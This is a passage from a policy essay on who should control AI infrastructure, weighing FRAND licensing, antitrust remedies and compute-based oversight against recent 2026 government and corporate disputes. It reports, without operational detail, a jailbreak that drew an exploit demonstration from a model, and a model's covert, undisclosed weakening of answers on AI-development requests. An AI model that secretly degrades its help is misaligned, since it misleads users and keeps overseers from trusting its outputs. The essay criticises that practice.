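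The newest decisions concern who sets the terms of a licence. Nokia had sued the computer makers Acer and Asus over video patents in several countries, and they asked an English court to set licence terms. Nokia then offered them an immediate interim licence, with three arbitrators to set the final terms. Each side would pick one arbitrator, and the third could not come from either side's home country. By the time of the hearing, the parties had nearly agreed on the interim payments, so they mainly disputed whether a judge or the arbitrators should set the final ones.

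NIPC Law's *The Appeal in Acer v Nokia* (2026) explains that the Court of Appeal found Nokia had kept its promise by offering arbitration and an immediate licence, and that companies that turned the offer down were not willing licensees. White & Case's *Arbitration as the new forum for global FRAND disputes?* reports that the court permanently halted the English rate-setting case. Wolters Kluwer's *Come Together?* cautions against reading too much into the ruling, because the court did not decide whether offering arbitration without the immediate licence would be enough.

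In July the UK Supreme Court let Tesla challenge the fee that Avanci, a licensing agent, charges for 5G patents in cars (*Tesla, Inc and another v InterDigital Patent Holdings, Inc and others*, 2026). Avanci licenses about 170,000 patents from some 65 owners as a single package and has made no FRAND promise itself. The court held that the owners' promises arguably still apply when the owners license through an agent, but a trial has yet to decide whether they do. The answer would matter for AI because developers often sell their models through other companies' clouds, and they could easily avoid a promise that lapsed whenever a reseller was involved.

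### The three words applied to safety terms

Fairness in these cases is largely a matter of procedure, and the steps in the Huawei case carry over well to safety. If a cloud provider thought a customer's model was too willing to discuss drug doses, it would have to identify the answers it objected to, propose a specific written change, and state the test it would use to check the change. The customer could accept or propose something else, such as a warning in place of a refusal. If they still disagreed, a third party would decide. In the meantime, the customer would offer security, perhaps by blocking the disputed answers, and the provider could not disconnect the customer. An emergency would need its own rule, such as the short suspension discussed earlier.

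Under Robart's method, a term is reasonable if the developer would have accepted it when it could still choose another supplier. This test excludes the power the controller has only because the developer now depends on its infrastructure. A developer choosing a cloud provider would probably have accepted a rule against attacking other customers, since any provider would insist on one, but it would probably have refused to give the provider a say over its model's political views.

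But nobody in that imaginary negotiation represents the people a model might hurt, so two companies bargaining freely could agree on no safety terms at all. The method is good at detecting terms that serve the controller's own interests, though it doesn't help decide how much protection outsiders need. The four questions from the disputes over nails and telephones suit that better.

Non-discrimination needs a stricter reading for safety than the one the Supreme Court gave it for prices. Samsung's discount did not make Unwired Planet's patents worth less, so it was weak evidence of whether Huawei's price was right. An exemption from a safety term is stronger evidence of whether the term is justified. If a provider forbids nine customers to publish their model weights and lets a tenth do so, then either the provider can show that the tenth's model is less dangerous, or it does not believe the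 ban is necessary. Terms may still differ according to risk, since a small translation model needs fewer restrictions than one that can break into networks.

FRAND law offers little guidance on whether a controller must obey its own terms, because a patent owner does not pay itself royalties. The St. Louis railway case is a better guide. Maurer and Scotchmer, in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine*, recall that the Supreme Court required the bridges' owners to treat outside railways as nearly equally to themselves as possible, in cost as well as use. They also point out that prices stayed down because the terminal company covered its costs and paid no dividends, and that equal treatment alone would not have achieved this.

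Equal safety rules have a similar weakness. A rule that every model must answer all lawful requests places no extra burden on a controller whose model already does so. A controller that follows its own rule shows that it can accept the rule, which is useful evidence of sincerity, but it may still have written the rule to suit its product.

### Three sample clauses

The first clause reads: "The customer will not let its models be used to write software that spreads by itself and damages computers." Both sides can tell roughly what it forbids, and an arbitrator could settle most disputes by running the model. Almost any supplier would ask for it, so a developer with a free choice would have accepted it. But defenders also write such software to test their own networks, so the clause needs an exception for security work, with published criteria that the provider's own model should also have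 to meet. With that exception, the clause is fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory.

The second is a duty to pass the controller's audit: "The customer will submit each new model to the provider's safety audit and release it only if it passes." This could be a valuable check, but it also gives a competitor an early look at every unreleased model and a way to delay it. If the developer replaces its model every eight weeks, a four-week audit keeps each one off the market for half that time.

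A fair version would have the provider publish the test in advance and decide by a deadline. As with the pathogen ban described earlier, an outside laboratory would test both the provider's and the customer's models and report only the result. The customer should also be able to submit an equivalent audit from another auditor. This option matters most for pluralism, because customers that all rely on one test share its blind spots.

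The third clause lets the provider withdraw access whenever, in its sole discretion, it considers the customer's models dangerous. This fails all three FRAND requirements. The procedure cannot be fair because the clause sets out no steps for withdrawal. The clause also doesn't specify a danger, so nobody can assess whether the customer would have agreed to guard against it. And since the provider need not give reasons, a customer could not show that the provider had treated someone else better.

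Providers have a legitimate reason to resist a closed list of dangers, though. Nobody can list every danger of a model that does not exist yet, and a provider bound to such a list would have to keep serving a customer whose model caused a serious harm the list left out. The short emergency suspension discussed earlier would cover such a case if the contract allowed it for unforeseen serious harms.

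Rewriting the safety clause would achieve little if the provider could still threaten to end the contract by giving notice, as SpaceX can from January. Any FRAND-style promise about safety would also have to cover ordinary termination, at least for as long as the customer needs to switch providers.

### Where the analogy fails

Most controllers of AI infrastructure have made no such promise. The closest is Musk's remark on social media that SpaceX would offer compute on fair terms, which he did not address to any particular party. Standards bodies get these promises because they ask before the industry has committed to a technology, when they can still choose another. No equivalent body chooses the industry's data centres. A very large customer could ask for a promise before signing a contract, and a government could ask before granting subsidies or building permits, but a small developer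 has no similar opportunity.

Royalties are also easy to compare because they are sums of money paid for the use of patents. A court deciding whether 4 cents is too much can look at what others pay. Safety conditions have no common unit, so whether a ban on publishing weights is harsher than a compulsory audit depends on what the developer believes about open models. A court could compare the financial cost of each condition, but the main loss to a developer that disagrees with a safety term may be having to do something it thinks is wrong.

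Mistakes are also harder to correct in safety disputes than in patent disputes. In Acer v Nokia, the trial judge split each interim payment into a sum Nokia could keep and a sum it might have to return. If the arbitrators set a lower rate, Nokia can repay the difference and nobody is much worse off. But if a court lets an unsafe model keep running during a dispute, it cannot reverse the harm afterwards.

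That suggests making the interim terms the more cautious ones, but then the controller gets its way for as long as the dispute lasts. Acer filed its claim in June 2025, and the court listed the trial for the end of June 2026. An AI model can be obsolete after a year, so the interim terms would often be the only ones ever applied to it. An arbitrator would have to decide within weeks for the procedure to protect anyone.

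FRAND also has a more basic mismatch with safety pluralism, which needs developers to differ. Technical standards exist to make products alike, and FRAND gives everyone access to the same specification. Even a perfectly even-handed safety code could therefore defeat pluralism.

### Two proposals for AI

Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, borrow directly from FRAND. They focus on inference, the running of finished models for customers, and expect that a provider seeking to hurt its rivals would do so without raising prices. It could answer their requests more slowly, refuse more of them or keep the best features for its own products.

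Their remedy, Neutral Inference, applies only to a provider that meets three conditions. Many products depend on its service and could not easily switch, the service stays clearly ahead of close substitutes, and the provider sells its own products in competition with its customers. Such a provider would have to serve outside customers as well as it serves its own products, after allowing for differences in cost and risk. It would also have to keep records showing why its models choose one outside tool over another, and offer similar buyers the same terms, with a quick way of settling disputes.

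Auditors would enforce the first duty by sending test requests and comparing the results. They might flag a gap, such as one in refusal rates, that stayed above 15% for a week, unless the provider had documented an objective reason. If a provider refused 2.0% of its own assistant's requests and 2.4% of a rival's for a week, it would have to explain the difference. No one would need to see the model's weights or users' data.

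This would catch a safety filter that was stricter for competitors than for the provider's own product, which is a gap in existing law. The weak point is the documented reason. Besanson and Celani themselves note that a provider can plausibly attribute unequal treatment to safety or the prevention of abuse, and an auditor who measures response times cannot tell whether that is true. Sometimes it will be true, because a provider can watch closely how people use its own app but sees much less of what happens inside a customer's. It may therefore have good grounds for offering a risky feature only in its own app. Strict equality would force it to drop the feature or release it to people it cannot supervise.

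The triggers may also be hard to apply to models, whose leads have tended to last months. A provider could meet the second trigger in spring and no longer meet it by autumn. The duties concern equal service, so they would allow any safety rule, however intrusive, that the provider applied to everyone. In the United States, the duties would probably need new legislation, since the courts are reluctant to order companies to do business with others.

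In a Brookings commentary, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) make a broader demand. They want to bar companies that sell access to models from unjustly discriminating on price, speed or quality. Providers could not cut off a customer for competing with them, or use a customer's data to copy its product. Their main example is Windsurf, a coding tool that ran on Claude. Anthropic cut off its access in mid-2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy it, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to keep selling Claude to such a company.

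Nobody claimed that Windsurf was unsafe, so a ban on discrimination would have covered the case. But under such a ban, the next provider in Anthropic's position would have a strong incentive to claim a safety concern. The proposal includes no way to test that claim, so the outcome would depend on how "unjust" was interpreted. A loose reading would allow most excuses, while a strict one could force a developer to sell a dangerous model to any paying customer, which is the limit on developers' caution that most damages independent safety judgment. An explicit safety defence, with the burden of proof on the provider, would remove much of the difficulty.

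Model providers are also a debatable place to start, since an application maker can usually switch models more easily than a developer can switch data centres. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, would apply equal-access rules to infrastructure throughout the supply chain and might also bar companies from owning several of its layers. A cloud provider with no model of its own would gain nothing from finding a customer's model unsafe, so although it could still be wrong, its mistakes would be easier to accept as honest.

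### Conditional access in gene editing and search

Some patent owners already license with ethical conditions. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, holds important patents on CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. When it licensed them to the seed company Monsanto in 2016, it barred Monsanto from using CRISPR to make gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population. It also barred Monsanto from making plants with sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year, and from using the technique on tobacco for smoking.

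These are defined misuses, like the first sample clause, and they leave the licensee free to do everything else. The Broad does not sell seeds, so it had no obvious commercial motive. But it chose the list alone, and only the first item is a safety rule in the ordinary sense. The ban on sterile seeds protects farmers' independence, and the ban on tobacco reflects a view about smoking. Someone who thought a gene drive against mosquitoes that carry malaria would save lives would have had nobody to appeal to.

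The conditions also apply only to those who need the licence, and only until the patents expire. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, a criminal court punished him, and patents played no part. An AI controller's conditions may be harder to evade, because a developer cannot run a model on machines that the provider has switched off, whereas a scientist can use a published technique without permission and risk a lawsuit.

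In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, and in September 2025 he ordered it to share some of its search data with "qualified competitors", a group that can include makers of AI chatbots. The Justice Department and the states that sued, rather than Google, decide who qualifies, with advice from a technical committee of experts in fields such as software, AI and data security. An applicant must meet security standards, accept regular audits, show that it plans to compete in search and pose no risk to national security.

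This is close to what a FRAND procedure for safety would need, and it improves on the EU's arrangement for Android, in which Google writes the standards and approves the certifiers. The committee checks only that a competitor will protect the data of people who used Google, and has no say over what the competitor's search engine tells its own users. A committee that supervised access to a data centre could likewise check that a tenant kept its model's weights secure and let the tenant decide what the model refuses.

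A court must find that a company broke antitrust law before it can order the company to share its data. The government sued Google in October 2020, almost five years before the remedy, and few companies that control AI infrastructure are as plainly dominant as Google is in search. The remedy is also still unsettled. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Judge Mehta to suspend the data-sharing in the meantime, and the government, which had wanted a harsher remedy, cross-appealed in February.

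## The case that concentration helps oversight

Some people who worry about AI want to use a controller's power to make AI safer. Courts and regulators, by contrast, have built procedures to restrain such power over telephones, patents and search data. Those who favor concentration argue that a few suppliers are easier to watch than many, that a controller can act fast, that developers will cut fewer corners if there are fewer of them, and that a small group can agree on precautions that a large one never would. These claims concern different layers of the supply chain, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

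### A few places to watch

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the standard argument for the first claim. A government overseeing AI could track data, algorithms or compute. People can copy data and algorithms and hide them on a laptop, but large amounts of compute fill buildings and draw a lot of electricity. Inspectors can count the chips, suppliers can withhold them, and very few companies make them.

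A large training run would be hard to hide from the owner of the data center where it takes place. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any run above 10²⁶ operations. If a chip of Nvidia's H100 generation performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of that size would occupy roughly 30,000 chips for about three months and draw about 40 megawatts.

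*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes making cloud providers intermediaries for regulators, much as banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Providers would secure the machines, keep records, check customers' claims about their work and cut off customers who break the law. Providers already know how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how heavily the chips communicate. From this they can often tell a large training run from the everyday running of a finished model, without reading the customer's data.

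Having few cloud providers makes it easier to detect a large run split among them. Suppose a developer splits a run of 10²⁶ operations among three clouds, which perform 40%, 30% and 30% of the work. No cloud's share exceeds the threshold, but a regulator who collects records from all three can add the shares together. Collecting those records is manageable with a handful of large clouds and much harder with several hundred small ones.

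The main objection is that compute measures a project's size, not its danger. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and danger is uncertain and keeps changing. Toby Ord pointed out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that developers can also improve results by using more compute each time a model answers, which a threshold on training compute would miss. Defenders reply that a threshold only selects the projects worth examining, and that cloud providers can see heavy inference too. This is a good reply for today's largest projects, but it weakens as the compute needed for any given capability falls, because more suppliers can then provide that compute.

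Better thresholds would also not close the gap left by companies that train models in their own data centres. Google trains Gemini this way, as SpaceX does Grok, so neither has an outside compute provider to report on it. An intermediary can monitor Anthropic, which rents compute, much more easily than it can monitor the companies Anthropic rents from.

### The export order of June 2026

The strongest recent evidence about speed comes from the American government. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.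 According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

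The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest public case for the order, made by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides had shown officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards that amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and resorted to export controls when Anthropic refused.

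Anthropic replied that the technique was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. When Anthropic later tested this, eight models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, produced the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

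#### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department had used "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and it takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. A 2018 statute lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require a licence where an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But the order covered every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

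The harder question was whether someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received an export, since the model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the law already covered it.

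There are two arguments on the other side. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain the information needed to build a cyber weapon. Commerce could also argue that giving access to a model gives the model away, because a competitor can train a copy on a large number of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds neither convincing. The letter targeted the models, not particular answers. The rules also don't treat a foreign national's access to a finished program as an export just because a determined engineer could work out its source code.

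Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. Anthropic itself negotiated, which the law firm HSF Kramer thinks may get faster results than litigation. Commerce let selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. Both models were available again the next day.

#### The terms of the withdrawal

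Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick gave no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal, and that the detailed terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. Other developers received no rule to follow.

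Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had regarded the behaviour as a borderline case involving routine defensive work but blocked it anyway, so the government's judgment replaced Anthropic's on this point.

#### A brake or a power without a standard

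Someone who believes Sacks will see a safety brake that worked, because officials learned of a dangerous fault, the developer would not act, and the model was offline by the end of the evening. Neither competition law nor FRAND litigation works that quickly. The developer also came back with tighter safeguards and promised government testers early access. Concentration made this possible because one company ran the model, so one letter was enough even though Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resold it.

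The other reading is that the government could restrict a model but had no rule for deciding when to do so. Rozenshtein calls the order a "standardless export letter" and notes that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order protected nobody from this technique, since anyone who wanted the same help could immediately get it from a competitor. The government's own tests also support this reading. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the order and found both extraordinarily strong.

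The order is therefore good evidence that a controller can act within hours, but not that it will act well. Commerce could have sent the letter just as quickly and included a description of the fault, a date on which the suspension would lapse, and a promise to treat every model with that fault the same way. Adding these would have taken no more than an evening. Anthropic has said that government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law, so the dispute was as much about the procedure as about the government's power to block models.

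The chokepoints that Sastry and colleagues had in mind also contributed little to the speed. Commerce wrote to the developer, not to a chip maker or cloud provider, and Amazon found the fault by prompting the model, which any customer could have done. Amazon's position as an investor and supplier probably mattered more in getting the report to the White House. A small security firm with the same finding might have waited much longer for an answer.

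### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

Three months earlier, the same government had pressured the same company for being too strict. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and by 2026 Anthropic's contract terms let them use it for offensive cyber operations and much intelligence work, but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Most of these facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out what neither side disputed.

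In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that all of the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" of the models, which put a ceiling on the restrictions a supplier could impose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered to drop most of the company's remaining limits on Claude, but not those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

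At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide its services without the limits. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

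Hegseth made the designation under two statutes, so the litigation has split. On 27 August, Judge Lin struck down one designation and the wider bans. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also noted that Anthropic cannot access Claude once it is running in the department's systems and has no technical way to enforce its limits. The department remained free to choose another vendor.

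Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on procurement security. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the law covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using old versions forever.

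Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the statute as aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

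The department also had a safety argument. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. Many people would also rather have an elected government decide how to fight than a company. But these are reasons to buy from someone else, as Anthropic's lawyer argued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They are much weaker reasons to bar contractors from using Claude on unrelated work.

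Anthropic kept its two limits and puts the cost in the billions of dollars. The eight companies that signed with the department in May presumably accepted the clause, since Hegseth had required it in every contract. People who want a powerful controller for safety reasons usually imagine it setting minimum safety standards. Between February and June, Washington used its leverage over one developer first to remove restrictions and then to add them, and the structure of the supply chain did not determine which it would do.

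### Fewer developers, less racing

The third claim is that developers who fear a rival will finish first have a reason to skimp on safety, and that more rivals should make this worse. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works well with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

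Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, even their own, and that all the teams choose the same *s*. One of them considers shaving off a small amount *d*. Its chance of winning rises by about *d*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, so it gains *esd*/*μ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less safe by *d*, so it loses *d*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

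*s* = *μ* / (*ne*)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters little (*μ* = 1), full enmity (*e* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 80% | 90% |
| Skill matters more (*μ* = 2), full enmity | 0% | 33% | 60% | 80% |
| Skill matters little, low enmity (*e* = 0.25) | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |

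Risk rises with the number of teams, *n*, and the enmity between them, *e*. In this version only the product *ne* matters, so halving the enmity reduces risk as much as halving the number of teams. A policy that merged several friendly developers into two bitter rivals could leave the world no safer.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information increases the risk. With full enmity and *μ* = 1, two teams that each know their own capability run a 67% risk, the same as three teams with no information about capability, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks. This matters for the case for concentration because a few firms that poach each other's staff and test each other's models will know a good deal about where they stand. Extra teams also do not always add risk. If each team knows its own capability and enmity is as low as 0.1, a third team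 lowers the risk slightly, from about 39% to 37.5%, because the best of three is likely to be further ahead and can be more cautious.

Critics of the race model mostly attack its assumption of a single winner. Frontier developers now release rival systems within weeks of one another, and the runner-up still earns billions. A developer that expects to sell next year's system has a reason to avoid a scandal this year. The race model also leaves out rivals who find each other's mistakes. Its defenders can answer that it was never about ordinary products, and that the single prize may reappear if one developer's AI starts to improve itself. Nobody can test that yet, so the result is best taken as a reason to worry about the last stretch of a race rather than a measure of present risk.

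Even if the model is right, it supports concentration among developers less clearly than it first seems to. Suppose someone can impose a minimum safety level of 0.6 on the five teams with an 80% risk. Every team would prefer a lower level, so all stay at 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. Cutting the field to two teams would have left it at 50%. If one of the five is out of the enforcer's reach, perhaps in another country, its best choice is a safety level of 0.4. It then wins about two races in five, and the overall risk is about 48%. The minimum therefore lowers the risk more than cutting the field to two, and it keeps five developers. It does need an enforcer who can check all the teams and who follows the same rule if it is also in the race.

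### Agreements among a few laboratories

Developers could also set such a floor by agreement. If five firms each independently have a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, all five accept 59% of the time. With 20 firms, all accept 12% of the time. After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A few companies with long-standing contacts could start on that within weeks.

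The legal obstacle is antitrust, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines. American courts almost automatically condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most other agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks courts would probably allow joint testing, incident reports and shared safety research, as long as the companies did not discuss prices or release dates.

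A joint pause is much riskier because it restricts output. Felstead examines four versions that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each, when one laboratory's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other laboratories stop work too.

| Version | What binds the laboratories | Antitrust risk in Felstead's view |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Public pressure only | Low, since there is no agreement |
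| Pausing agreement | A contract among them | High, since a court may treat it as a plain limit on output |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor | Uncertain, but an independent auditor and objective tests help |
| Legal requirement | A statute or regulation | None |

He proposes several remedies. A 1993 statute already guarantees that courts judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could add a narrow exception for temporary, reviewable safety pauses. A 2015 law exempts companies that share information about cyber threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for frontier AI risks. The agencies could also reissue the collaboration guidelines they withdrew in December 2024.

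Those old guidelines show a problem with the claim that fewer firms can agree more easily. Under them, regulators would leave most collaborations alone if the partners together held no more than 20% of the market or, for research, if at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. An agreement among five dominant laboratories would meet neither condition. Having so few firms makes a safety agreement easier to reach, but it also makes the agreement look like a cartel, which it sometimes would be.

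It is also unclear how much the law has deterred companies from cooperating. Felstead relies largely on the companies' own requests for clarity, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without any exemption. Companies may have other reasons not to cooperate, such as protecting trade secrets. Felstead's distinction between sharing tests or warnings and pausing jointly is still useful for pluralism, because laboratories that share results can each decide how to respond, while a joint pause makes one decision for all of them. A joint pause is also already more suspect under the law.

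### How browsers discipline certificate authorities

The best precedent for a few private organisations enforcing safety comes from web security. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a digital certificate confirming that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. A careless authority could let a criminal impersonate any site on the web, so browsers accept certificates only from authorities on an approved list. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, run the main lists through their root programmes.

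In 2017 Google engineers accused Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, of failing to supervise partners that had issued certificates in its name. They estimated that at least 30,000 certificates were affected, while Symantec admitted to 127. Rival authorities and independent researchers joined the argument, which took place on public mailing lists. Google then phased out trust in Symantec's old certificates during 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

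In 2024 Entrust lost its place among the certificate issuers that major browsers trust. It had issued thousands of certificates that broke formal rules and left many in use past the deadline for cancelling them. Mozilla published a list of the incidents in May and asked for an explanation. In June Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that autumn, citing a pattern of unkept promises to improve. Mozilla and Apple came to the same conclusion. Existing certificates kept working until they expired, so Entrust's customers had months to move to another issuer.

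The rules were public before anyone broke them. The browser makers and certificate authorities vote on shared minimum requirements, each root programme adds its own, and an authority may set stricter rules for itself. Anyone can look up newly issued certificates in public logs, so accusations are easy to check. The browser makers also gave their reasons in public, where an authority could respond.

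Having several browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust makes it easier to spot when one of them removes an authority on a pretext. Google runs its own certificate authority, so it could gain from removing a competitor from Chrome. If it did so without good grounds, Firefox and Safari would keep trusting the competitor, and anyone could read their reasons. The competitor still could not rely on those browsers alone, since few websites would buy a certificate that fails in Chrome.

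American cloud providers could copy much of this. They could publish common minimum requirements for the models they host, and give customers notice and reasons when they drop them. Two features of the web would be harder to reproduce. A website can replace its certificate in an afternoon, often for free, so a rejected authority's customers lose very little, while a rejected AI developer may need a year to find new machines. It is also clear whether a certificate meets the format rules, whereas officials and Anthropic looked at the same few prompts in June and disagreed about whether they had found a weapon.

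## The case that concentration hinders oversight

Browser makers can discipline a certificate authority fairly because the rules, evidence and arguments are public. Critics of concentrated control of AI argue that its controllers rarely work this openly. They say that a controller often profits from its own safety judgments and that its mistakes affect everyone who depends on it. They also say that outsiders lack the access to check its claims, and that the officials who should supervise it come to rely on it.

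### Judges who compete with the accused

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, researchers noticed a paragraph in its 319-page safety document, or system card, about requests for help with advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable would deliberately weaken its answers to these requests without telling the user, whereas it openly passed requests on cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and wanted to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". By the next day, after protests from researchers and some former employees, the company had apologised and promised to make the limits visible, but not to lift them.

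A developer that thinks AI research is moving too fast could sincerely want to slow others down, but Anthropic was not holding itself to its own rule. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, pointed out that the company would keep using its best model for the same research. The frontier would still advance, and Anthropic would be further ahead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the episode strengthened the suspicion that AI safety is hype to excuse monopoly. People who come to believe that will also discount warnings from companies with nothing to gain.

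A judge's interests can make its verdicts less reliable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. A neutral judge condemns 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones, so two thirds of the models it condemns are dangerous. A judge that competes with the developers also condemns 90% of the dangerous models, but it condemns 30% of the safe ones because each condemnation removes a rival. Only a quarter of the models it condemns are dangerous. The second judge protects the public just as well but does six times as much damage to developers of safe models. Someone who cares only about catastrophes might accept that harm.

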